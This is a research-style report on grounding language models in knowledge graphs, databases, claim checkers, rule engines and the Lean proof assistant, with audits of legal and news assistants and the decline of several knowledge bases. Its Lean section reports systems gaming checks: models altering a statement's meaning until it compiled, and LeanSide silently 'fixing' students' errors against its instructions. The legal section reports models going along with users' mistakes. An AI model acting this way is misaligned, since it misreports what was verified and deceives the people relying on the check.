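Gemma's figure and the one from Data Commons appear in the same sentence for the same claim, which allows an unusually direct comparison. On 101 test questions, Gemma's figures were right 5% to 17% of the time, depending on the model, and those from Data Commons were right about 58% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but the source was still wrong about 42% of the time, even though its statistics were mostly sound. The errors often came from the second step, where the program matched a question to the wrong statistic, such as one covering a slightly different group of people. The error rate that matters to a user is that of the whole chain, which can be high even with a carefully curated source if the search is poor.

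The second design retrieves data before the model writes. Gemma turns the user's question into several simpler ones, the program fetches tables that answer them, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes the answer with the tables in its prompt. Gemini copied figures from the tables correctly about 99% of the time, but Data Commons provided usable statistics for only about a quarter of the questions. In the formula, the design had low coverage and a small source error.

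It is doubtful that DataGemma's first design would help a current model. It helped Gemma because Gemma's own statistics were nearly always wrong. The figures retrieved were wrong 42% of the time, so the design would harm any model that got more than 58% of such statistics right unaided. However, a current model would also write more precise questions for Data Commons, which should lower that error rate.

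### Which questions repay the structure

Plain text does as well as a graph when some document states the answer in a sentence or two. This covers most simple factual questions, such as someone's birthday, even when the fact is obscure. Han and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both found no advantage for graphs on these questions, and text is far easier to prepare. Text is also the only practical source for explanations and arguments, because triples rarely record why something is true.

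A curated database has a clear advantage when the answer depends on many records at once, such as how many presidents had no children, or which of a company's customers made two claims in the same year. No single passage is likely to contain the answer, and a search that returns the five most similar passages cannot show that it has found every case. A query can count every record and give the same result each time. This advantage depends on the database being complete for the question. A company's list of its own claims usually is, but Wikidata often omits people's children.

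Chains of linked facts fall in between. Structure helps with them in most of these experiments, but the gains range from nothing for Llama 3 to eight points for GPT-5.1, and depend on how well the model writes queries or the program searches. Plain retrieval can sometimes follow the same chain in stages. A model that has found a list of presidents can look up each one's father separately, which takes more searches but needs no graph. Comparisons that allow plain retrieval only one search may therefore exaggerate what the graph adds.

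None of these experiments used general rules like those in Cyc. The graphs and databases hold facts about particular people, drugs, policies and places, so the gains are much stronger evidence for Wikidata and Data Commons than for hand-written common sense. The closest evidence on hand-written common sense is still the work on ConceptNet, where the gains were a few points at most and some of them remained after nearly the whole graph was deleted.

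## Checking a model's output with claim checkers, rule engines and proof assistants

Checking an answer after a model has written it was the first use that Lenat and Marcus proposed for Cyc. The three main kinds of check, from the loosest to the strictest, are:

- **A claim checker** splits an answer into single claims and looks each one up in text or a knowledge graph. A language model usually judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
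- **A rule engine** translates the answer into logic and tests whether it follows from a set of written rules.
- **A proof assistant** accepts a statement only with a complete formal proof, and checks every step.

A stricter check gives a stronger guarantee but works on fewer kinds of statement.

### One answer checked two ways

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a rule engine that Amazon sells and illustrates it with a park's admission policy. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which are worth $1 each and are sold in packs of five at $0.60 per credit. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to all spending. A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the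 low season, and a chatbot replies, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

A claim checker would treat this reply as one claim and retrieve the policy. The policy doesn't state the total, so the language model acting as judge has to calculate it. The obvious calculation supports the chatbot's reply. The discount reduces $37.50 to $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the reply.

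The rule engine works as follows:

1. In advance, a language model translates the policy into rules with named variables, such as "if it is the low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee".
2. Language models translate the question and reply into a premise (the visitor is a senior, it is the low season, and the visitor has $35.40) and a conclusion (the visitor cannot enter).
3. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, looks for a case where the rules and the premise hold but the conclusion is false.
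4. It finds one. A visitor who uses 15 credits faces a price of $38.125, and pays $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash. Tax brings the total to $35.34.

The visitor can therefore get in with six cents to spare. But the rules don't specify how many credits the visitor buys, and a visitor who buys none cannot enter, so the engine reports that the reply could be true or false and gives an example of each case. This is enough information for a person or a model to correct the reply.

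### What claim checkers miss and what they cannot judge

A claim checker can fail to find the evidence or fail to use it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures using a small open model and 293 claims from standard test sets. They first gave the checker small collections that contained the evidence. One search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

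The checker still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were definitely true or false, and in 33 of those cases it had all the evidence. The model abstained in 15 of those 33, and in the other 18 the program's consistency rules overturned the model's verdict. For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered its verdict as "supported". Since no passage supported the claim, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

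When the researchers switched to the full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model search repeatedly did not restore the lost accuracy. Both kinds of failure therefore matter, and a test that supplies the evidence will make a checker look much more accurate than it would be in use.

Stronger models make mistakes too. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from answers that older chatbots gave to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against web pages from approved sources, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim:

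| Annotators' verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 29.2% |
| Not something that can be true or false | 9.1% |

Annotators with a set of reliable sources could not settle 38% of the claims. The researchers dropped these and tested six models on the rest, giving each model the relevant page. GPT-5.1 agreed with the annotators on 74% of the claims and Claude Sonnet 5 on 75%. Answering "supported" every time would have scored 53%. Sonnet 5 was right on 77% of the claims that gave supplementary details but only 67% of those that directly answered the user's question, which matter most.

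Context can also mislead a checker. One small model marked 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim and the deciding passage, but 93% when also given the question and the full answer. It apparently treated the rest of the answer as evidence. The two commercial models were much less affected.

Different checkers can give very different results. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compares two of them on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck, a small specialised model, flagged 28.8% as unsupported, a general language model flagged 11.0%, and both flagged 8.7%. A hallucination rate measured with a single checker may therefore be off by a factor of two or more. The answer keys used to score checkers also contain errors. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), two annotators re-examined a sample of checkers' apparent errors and attributed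 38% of them to mistakes in the key or to debatable cases, so checkers are probably somewhat better than their scores suggest.

### Checking claims against a graph

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) turns each claim in a medical answer into a triple and checks it against both retrieved text and a medical knowledge graph. One claim was that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, when in fact it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. The retrieved text did not mention this, so the text checker gave the claim a 93% chance of being supported. The graph gave it a score of only 0.05, and the combined score was low enough to reject the claim. The graph held a fact that the text lacked, as supporters of curated knowledge hope it will.

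A checker may treat a gap in its graph as a contradiction. Ji and colleagues tested two graphs, which covered 62.7% and 94.2% of the pairs of terms in the claims. For answers written by the model Meditron3-8B, adding the smaller graph raised the share of claims marked as contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3%, while adding the larger one lowered it to 13.5%. But for another model's answers, the smaller graph halved the share. Coverage is therefore not the only cause, and the program also scored matches differently for the two graphs. As a precaution, the researchers use the graph only when the text strongly supports a claim and the graph strongly conflicts with it.

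Some checkers need no outside source. Wang and colleagues describe systems that turn an answer into a graph and look for contradictions within it. A check like this might have caught ChatGPT's two incompatible answers about whether Romeo dies, but it cannot catch a falsehood that is consistent with the rest of the answer.

Claims about obscure subjects are the hardest to check. *LLMpedia* reports an audit of 20,092 claims from its AI-written encyclopedia. As subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share shown to be false stayed below 2%. These results don't establish the paper's conclusion that the model states no more falsehoods about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, because nobody knows how many of the uncheckable claims are false. Kalai and Vempala's argument also implies that errors cluster on rare facts.

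### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon's rule engine, called Automated Reasoning checks, lets companies test a chatbot's answers against their own policies. Three language models translate each answer separately, and by default all three translations must agree. The engine then gives one of seven verdicts:

- **Valid:** the answer follows from the rules.
- **Invalid:** the answer contradicts the rules.
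- **Satisfiable:** the answer could be true or false, as in the park example.
- **Impossible:** the situation described contradicts the rules.
- **Ambiguous translation:** the three translations disagree.
- **No translation:** the policy's formal vocabulary has no terms for the answer.
- **Too complex:** the text or its translation is too long.

The results below come from An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Amazon. Their test set, which is not public, contains 377 correct answers to questions about policy documents and 186 faulty ones, most of which they made by altering correct answers. They ran every case three times, using rules that nobody had reviewed.

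| Checker | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 6.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Amazon, three translations | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 86.3% | 21.1% | 10.8% |
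| MiniCheck | 84.4% | 34.9% | 17.0% |

Amazon's engine stopped 98.2% of the faulty answers but failed to approve 85.1% of the correct ones. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning* (2026), Cook, who co-wrote the paper, says the service "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". The closest figure in the paper is 99.4% "soundness", the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Of the answers that Amazon's engine approved, 94.4% were correct. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 was 92.7%, but it approved nearly four times as many of the correct answers.

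Still, Sonnet 4.5 approved almost five times as many faulty answers. An and colleagues defend the engine's low approval rate on the grounds that one wrong promise to a customer may cost a bank or an airline more than many unnecessary referrals to staff. But the engine would save staff little work if they had to review every answer it did not approve.

The engine can also send its counterexamples back to the chatbot, which then revises its answer. On human-reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers approved from 9% to 46%. Repeated revision could produce answers that exploit a checker's blind spots, but there is some evidence that this engine is less prone to this. When the researchers allowed up to ten rounds on 14 questions that could not be answered from the documents, the engine eventually approved an answer to one of them, while the other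 checkers approved answers to between 9 and 14.

Several hours of human review of the rules for Ryanair's refund policy also raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. The number of faulty answers approved fell from two to none, but the test included only 18 faulty answers, so the true rate of approving them could still be above 10%.

Writing the rules has become far cheaper. Amazon's software turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules automatically, whereas the teams in the Halo Pilot spent about $10,000 on each page. But Halo's engineers also had to get the rules right, which still takes people's time.

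### Translation is the weak point

A rule engine reasons only about the formula it receives. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question into CycL, Cyc's logical language. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on 25 September 2022. The result looked good enough to amaze the Cyc team at first. Put back into English, it reads roughly as follows:

- There is a blue object.
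- The object is located in Paris.
- There is a date, which is 25 September 2022.
- The date touched the object.

The formula had no term for "you", and several of its relations had the wrong name or the wrong number or type of terms. An inference engine could reason correctly from this formula, conclude that dates never touch anything, and answer "no" even if the person asking had touched blue objects in Paris that day.

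The Halo Pilot avoided this problem by having people translate the questions by hand. How well models can now translate them depends heavily on the subject. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, tested models on FOLIO, a set of general reasoning problems in English, and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the official one. Their best model was correct on the first attempt for 44% of the problems, and at least once in ten attempts for 55%. It was a small model trained on translations by Claude Sonnet 3.7, so current large models should do better.

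*NeuroSTAR* (2026) covers a narrower task, translating requirements about the order of events, and reports 96.4% and 100% accuracy on its two strictest test sets. To get clean tests, the researchers first had to remove 48% of the existing data because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. When they turned to driving law, the main obstacle was that the formal language had no terms for much of what the law covers. Cyc's staff faced the same problem and had to add new terms as they went.

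### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof assistant has the same weakness. Lean, the proof assistant most widely used in current AI research, combines a formal language for mathematics with a kernel, a small program that checks each step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem, no matter who or what wrote the proof. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

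*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, attains its maximum. In a faithful version, the set has some point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. Swapping the order of "some x" and "every y" gives "for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. The two versions differ in the same way as all Swedes having one king and each having a mother. Lean would accept a proof of the swapped version, but that proof would not show that the function has a maximum. Another faulty version omits the condition that the set is not empty. This makes the statement false, so every attempt to prove it will fail, and someone might wrongly doubt the theorem itself.

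In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted how many translations Lean accepted as well formed, then had language models judge whether those were faithful to the original statements. GPT-5.2's translations needed approval from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so GPT-5.2 helped grade its own work. For the two newer models, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

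| Translator | Well formed | Well formed and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with a drafting tool, search and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 227 translations by GPT-5.2 with tools were well formed but wrong. Lean's error messages were partly responsible. When the researchers added only those messages, the number of well-formed translations rose from 54 to 203, and the number judged faithful rose from 45 to 127. But the number that Lean accepted and the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. The model often fixed an error by changing what the statement meant.

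The newer models are much better than the table suggests. Two AI reviewers examined the 54 well-formed translations by Astra and Opus 5.5 that the judge had rejected, and found translation errors in only four. They attributed the rest to the judge's mistakes or to defects in the textbook statements. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it reviewed some of its own translations, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training. Even so, probably around 90% of these translations are faithful.

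Zhang and colleagues point out that a judge's rejections become less informative as a translator improves. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. That share falls to 8% if only 1% of the translations are bad. The same arithmetic applies to claim checkers, so a checker that was useful with an old model may produce mostly false alarms with a more accurate one.

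A checker must also translate false statements faithfully. High accuracy on textbook statements is only weak evidence that it can, because nearly all of them are true. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (nearly 19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a slip such as leaving out a transpose, so that two matrices no longer had compatible sizes. Lean rejected the translation, and the software revised it until it passed, silently correcting the student's mistake even though its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning, right or wrong. A chatbot's false statements could pass a logical check in the same way.

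### Why checking works in mathematics

Lean users usually build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that hundreds of volunteers have written since 2017. It now has more than 200,000 theorems. Like Cyc, Mathlib is a large, hand-built store of formal knowledge, but it has been far more useful to people outside the project. Three conditions help to explain the difference.

The first is exact definitions. "Compact" has one meaning in Mathlib, and a theorem about compact sets holds for all of them. The theorem's conditions have to rule out any exceptions, whereas a commonsense rule such as "birds fly" can leave exceptions like penguins unstated.

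Mathlib relies on a small, trusted checker called the kernel. Contributors cannot add a theorem unless the kernel accepts its proof, so nobody has to trust the contributor. Cyc's staff had to check every assertion by hand, and even then most were true only by default.

The third is an open community. Anyone can read Mathlib, build on it and propose changes, which outsiders could not do with Cyc. A bad definition is therefore likely to cause trouble for someone who will then report it.

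These conditions also suit language models. A model can propose a hundred faulty proofs, and the kernel will reject them all with little computation. If the next proof passes, people need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

People do have to read the formal statements carefully. One of Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The formal translation looks right but is false, because Mathlib's convention is to treat the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions without containing the identity. Three human reviewers scored the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even experts can disagree about whether a formal statement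 means the same as an English one.

### What everyday knowledge lacks

Everyday knowledge could meet two of the three conditions. Volunteers built ConceptNet and Wikidata in the open, and a small kernel can check an argument about parents as easily as one about matrices. But everyday concepts lack the third, exact definitions. There is no precise point at which an expression becomes a smile, and most useful rules about smiling have exceptions.

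In mathematics, a proof from agreed axioms settles the question. But a proof assistant could verify an entire argument that a parent is smiling at a daughter's first step, and the parent might still be frowning. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) narrows this gap between proof and truth by using Lean to check claims about tables of data. The proof can show that a claim follows from the table, but the table may be wrong. The proof also doesn't settle whether the translation into Lean is faithful, which the paper treats as a separate question.

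Logical checks can also pass statements that mislead people. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people routinely infer more from a sentence than it strictly implies. If every patient in a trial recovered, it follows that some did, but most readers told that "some patients recovered" will assume that others did not. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to catch such cases, since the models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

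### How close law and company policy come

Some fields outside mathematics, such as law and company policy, come closer to meeting these conditions. Their rules are already written down, and the people who write them can define terms as they please. The park's policy, for example, defines a senior as someone over 65. A court or company can settle unclear cases. The same rules apply to thousands of people, so a few days spent formalising them may be worthwhile. An and colleagues mention Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into code. It has built-in support for general rules with exceptions, the pattern that makes "birds fly" awkward in ordinary logic.

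Ryanair's refund policy shows why it is difficult to translate a written policy into formal rules. A passenger may be entitled to a refund if the departure is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy doesn't make clear whether this includes someone who took the delayed flight. A formal rule has to choose one reading. The policy also begins by saying that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The automatic translation turned the opening statement into a strict rule, so when a chatbot correctly answered that a passenger who was denied boarding could get a refund, the rule engine marked the situation as impossible.

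The engine did identify the two rules that clashed, so a person could repair them. The airline could also resolve the five-hour question by rewriting its policy, whereas nobody has the authority to set the meaning of everyday words. Formal checking therefore looks most promising for rules about fees, dates and eligibility, where the organisation that runs the chatbot also controls their wording. It is less suited to laws that depend on words such as "reasonable", which legislators often leave vague on purpose so that courts can judge each case.

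## Records of grounded assistants and knowledge bases in use

Many people use assistants that look up sources before they answer. An Ofcom survey found that a fifth of Britons get news through AI (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Tests of such products cover everything a user depends on, including the company's database, search software and model, while most experimenters build a simpler version themselves. But outsiders cannot stop a company from changing its product, or switch off the database to measure its effect.

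### Three legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both keep huge collections of statutes and court decisions and mark decisions that later courts have overturned. LexisNexis advertised its AI assistant as giving "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these companies' products and, for comparison, GPT-4 with no database. They registered their 202 questions in advance so they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote a decision, and 22 contained a mistake about the law. The researchers marked every answer by hand. A marker who had not seen the first marks agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48.

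An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused or gave no source. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
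| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI has the most carefully curated source of the three, about 90,000 documents from Thomson Reuters' own lawyer-editors. Those documents did not cover many questions, and nearly half of the tool's complete answers were wrong. Westlaw's high error rate may be partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and so contained more claims that could be false.

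All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the comparison favours them because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, while the legal tools could refuse to answer. When the two Thomson Reuters tools responded, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, so some of their advantage came from answering fewer questions.

### Invented, misread and outdated law

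Invented sources are the best-known failure. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The legal tools invented sources less often, though Westlaw's assistant described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. A program can catch an invented statute or case by checking whether it appears in a complete database.

Citations to real sources that do not support the claim are harder to catch than invented ones. Of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail, only one involves an invented text, and most of the others misstate a real case. Westlaw's assistant reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*. In a dispute over the game *Second Life*, it credited the court with a position that the court had only attributed to the defendant. When asked about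 notable opinions by a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Because the link worked, the citation was free of hallucination in LexisNexis's narrow sense.

Some answers relied on outdated law. A California decision, *Arturo D.*, had allowed police to search a car without a warrant for a driver's identity documents. Lexis+ AI described it as good law and, as support, cited the decision that overturned it. Ask Practical Law AI gave a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. Thomson Reuters' editors had kept their source up to date, and all three articles the assistant cited discuss the change.

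Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved, and estimated how often each cause contributed to a hallucination. Several causes could apply to the same answer.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The answer relied on law that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
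| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A program that checked every cited decision against a list of overturned ones would have prevented some of the errors in the second row. The row's total is only an upper limit on how many, because it also includes law from the wrong court or state. A good legal ontology might have helped with the first row. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, Lexis+ AI retrieved a definition of "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. But a knowledge base could do little about the third row, where the model often had the right document and misread it.

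These companies already had much of the curated knowledge that would have helped. Westlaw puts a red flag on decisions that are no longer good law. Its assistant sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the program writes its answer first, then adds citations and leaves out the flagged ones. If so, readers still got the incorrect rule but not the flagged citation, which was their best clue that the rule was wrong.

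### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a wider test with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, and their journalists graded the answers. The broadcasters are not neutral judges, because they compete with these assistants for audiences and want regulators to act against them.

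The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major inaccuracies 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. It had significant sourcing problems in 72%, while the other three assistants were all below 25%, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35% for significant problems of any kind, so the overall 45% reflects Gemini's results as much as the performance of assistants in general.

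The EBU's categories are also broader than those in the legal study. The sourcing figure includes answers that gave no source, though those answers may be true. The accuracy figure combines made-up details with outdated facts. The AI Track's *AI Assistants Misrepresent News in Nearly Half of Responses, Study Finds* recounts that ChatGPT named Francis as pope months after his death. A current knowledge base would have fixed that error, because the question has a single answer that volunteers update quickly. It would have been less useful when Gemini misstated changes to a law on disposable vapes, because triples rarely record what a law says in enough detail. A checker needs the BBC's article to find a claim that an assistant has wrongly attributed to the BBC.

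The BBC had run a similar test on its own journalism earlier in 2025. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one, according to the security association ASIS. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* explains that the broadcasters wanted to repeat the research regularly. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU's campaign was still using the October 2025 figures in July 2026, which suggests that it had no newer ones. All four companies have released new models since then, so the old error rates are a poor guide to current products.

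In a 2026 test, the broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. Few live tests include a comparison group, and this one is useful because people who stop using an assistant will probably go back to a search engine. The results in Jordaan (2026), *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, are less encouraging. Chatbots in those audits could get the facts right but still handle context badly, and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

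Chatbots have also cited Russian propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). The source is real and may support the claim, but it is unreliable. A curated list of outlets to exclude would help more here than a store of facts, and would take far less work to maintain.

### Real users and changing products

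Neither the legal study nor the EBU's used a random sample of the questions people ask. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and they don't present their rates as estimates for ordinary use. Only the companies know what lawyers type into these tools. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's assistant three times and granted it only after they had published their first results. The answers from LexisNexis's tool changed during the tests, and the company released a new version soon afterward.

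Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Most users would therefore miss a real source that does not support the claim, since nothing looks wrong until they open it. A laboratory test that counts errors per answer does not measure how many of them a reader would notice.

### How a store of facts goes stale

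The mistake about the pope came from a fact that had once been true. Statements in a knowledge base also go out of date unless somebody keeps editing them. Suppose that 5% of the statements are wrong at the start and that 3% of the correct ones become false each year. After ten years without edits, about 30% would be wrong. Following the knowledge base would then lower the accuracy of any model that could answer more than 70% of the same questions correctly without it.

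Commonsense facts, such as that dogs have tails, go out of date much more slowly than the facts in Wikidata, so the rules in Cyc need less of this kind of correction. But the software around a knowledge base becomes outdated regardless of what the knowledge base contains, and the people who maintain it leave.

| Knowledge base | Size | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 2.4 billion facts | Closed to edits in 2015, then shut down | Wikidata was better placed to lead |
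| OpenCyc | 2.1 million facts | Withdrawn in 2017 | People mistook it for the whole of Cyc |
| ConceptNet | over 21 million links | Little sign of updates since 2021 | Its lead developer left the company behind it |
| Wikidata's query service | over 120 million items | Split in 2025 | The database software could not cope with the size |

### Freebase and the price of checking

Freebase opened to the public in 2007, and Google bought the company behind it in 2010. Freebase grew to cover 44 million subjects, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. In December 2014 Google announced that it would close Freebase and help move the data to Wikidata. Douglas (2014), in *Announcement*, explained that Wikidata was growing fast and had an active community. Google stopped accepting edits to Freebase on 31 March 2015.

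Moving Freebase's data to Wikidata was difficult because Wikidata's volunteers want a source for each fact. Many of Freebase's facts came from Wikipedia and named it as their source, which did not meet that requirement. So Google built a tool that suggested a source for each fact and let a volunteer approve it. Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues (2016) describe the tool in *From Freebase to Wikidata*.

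In the discussion below the announcement, a Freebase user named Spencer Kelly estimated that a practised person with good software could make about 3,000 judgements in an afternoon, so checking every fact would take 898,000 afternoons. If an afternoon is half a working day, that comes to about 1,800 person-years, nearly as many as Cycorp spent building Cyc. Kelly thought many of the facts were too obvious to need checking. Denny Vrandečić, who helped found Wikidata, replied that its community would have to decide.

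The estimate is rough, but it shows why people seldom check large knowledge bases in full. It covers only a single pass, and some facts would change before the checkers finished. Freebase had paid freelancers for years to make such judgements.

Copies of Freebase are still available, and most of the graph-search experiments described earlier rely on it. On its *Data Dumps* page, Google calls the copies "substantially out of date" and offers no support for them.

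### OpenCyc and ConceptNet

In OpenCyc's *Project Update* (2002), Lenat said that Cycorp was "100%" committed to releasing a free version of Cyc. He wanted outsiders to extend it and use it as a shared vocabulary for connecting their own ontologies. The last version came out in June 2012, with 239,000 concepts and about 2.1 million facts, most of them about how categories nest. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc around March 2017, saying that the separate versions had diverged and that technical users mistook the free fragment for Cyc itself.

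That may well be true, but the decision left people who had built on OpenCyc with a copy that Cycorp would no longer correct. This affected ConceptNet, among other projects, because it had imported OpenCyc's top-level categories.

ConceptNet depended on one company, Luminoso, and largely on one of its founders, Robyn Speer. Version 5.8 came out in May 2020, when programs were querying ConceptNet over 500,000 times a day, according to Gilbane. Speer left Luminoso in April 2021. On the last day there, Speer (2021) wrote that ConceptNet would continue and that future news would appear on another site. The old blog has had no posts since. In December 2025 the main site, ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, still listed Speer as leading its development, and its sample data still referred to version 5.7. In April 2026 a software directory, awesome.facts.dev's *conceptnet5*, listed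 the last code change as over two years old.

Most of ConceptNet's links come from Wiktionary, whose volunteers sometimes change the layout of their entries. According to Speer's notes on version 5.8, ConceptNet's software could no longer read the current English edition by 2020, so Speer updated only the French and German entries, which dated from 2016. Version 5.8 therefore lacked the new English words and corrections that volunteers had already added to Wiktionary.

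The same release removed some offensive associations. A dictionary entry can explain that a word is a slur, but ConceptNet's software had turned such entries into bare links between the slur and an ordinary word. Speer used Wiktionary's warning labels to filter them out, then checked many of the results by hand. Speer could do this only in English and asked users to report anything left over. The filter did not significantly change ConceptNet's scores on standard tests, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

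### Wikidata's checks and its split

Wikidata is much better maintained. Volunteers edit it constantly and can attach rules to its relations, for example that a person normally has only one place of birth. Software flags entries that break a rule, and a person decides whether each is an error or a real exception.

The trouble has been with Wikidata's query service, which lets programs search the whole graph. It runs on Blazegraph, a database program that nobody has maintained since Amazon acquired it in 2018, according to *New Database Back End for WDQS*, a 2026 Wikimedia proposal. As Wikidata grew, the service became slow and unstable. Entries for scholarly articles made up about half of the graph, so in 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation moved them into a separate one. Its engineers switched off the old service that covered both on 20 January 2026, according to a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator,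 the foundation's task tracker.

According to Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*, the split left the data on the website unchanged. But a query that joins articles to other entries, such as one for papers about a particular disease, must now draw on two services. Until its author rewrites it, the query may fail or return incomplete results. A language model that relies on such queries would suddenly lose access to some facts that are still in Wikidata.

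The change disrupted tools such as Scholia, which uses Wikidata to build profiles of researchers and topics. In December, *Rescuing Scholia* (2025) warned that the project no longer had funding and might not survive the change. Over the following weeks, volunteers rewrote its queries and moved it to a copy of the full graph that runs on newer software. In January 2026, the main Scholia site still displayed a notice that it could reach only part of the data.

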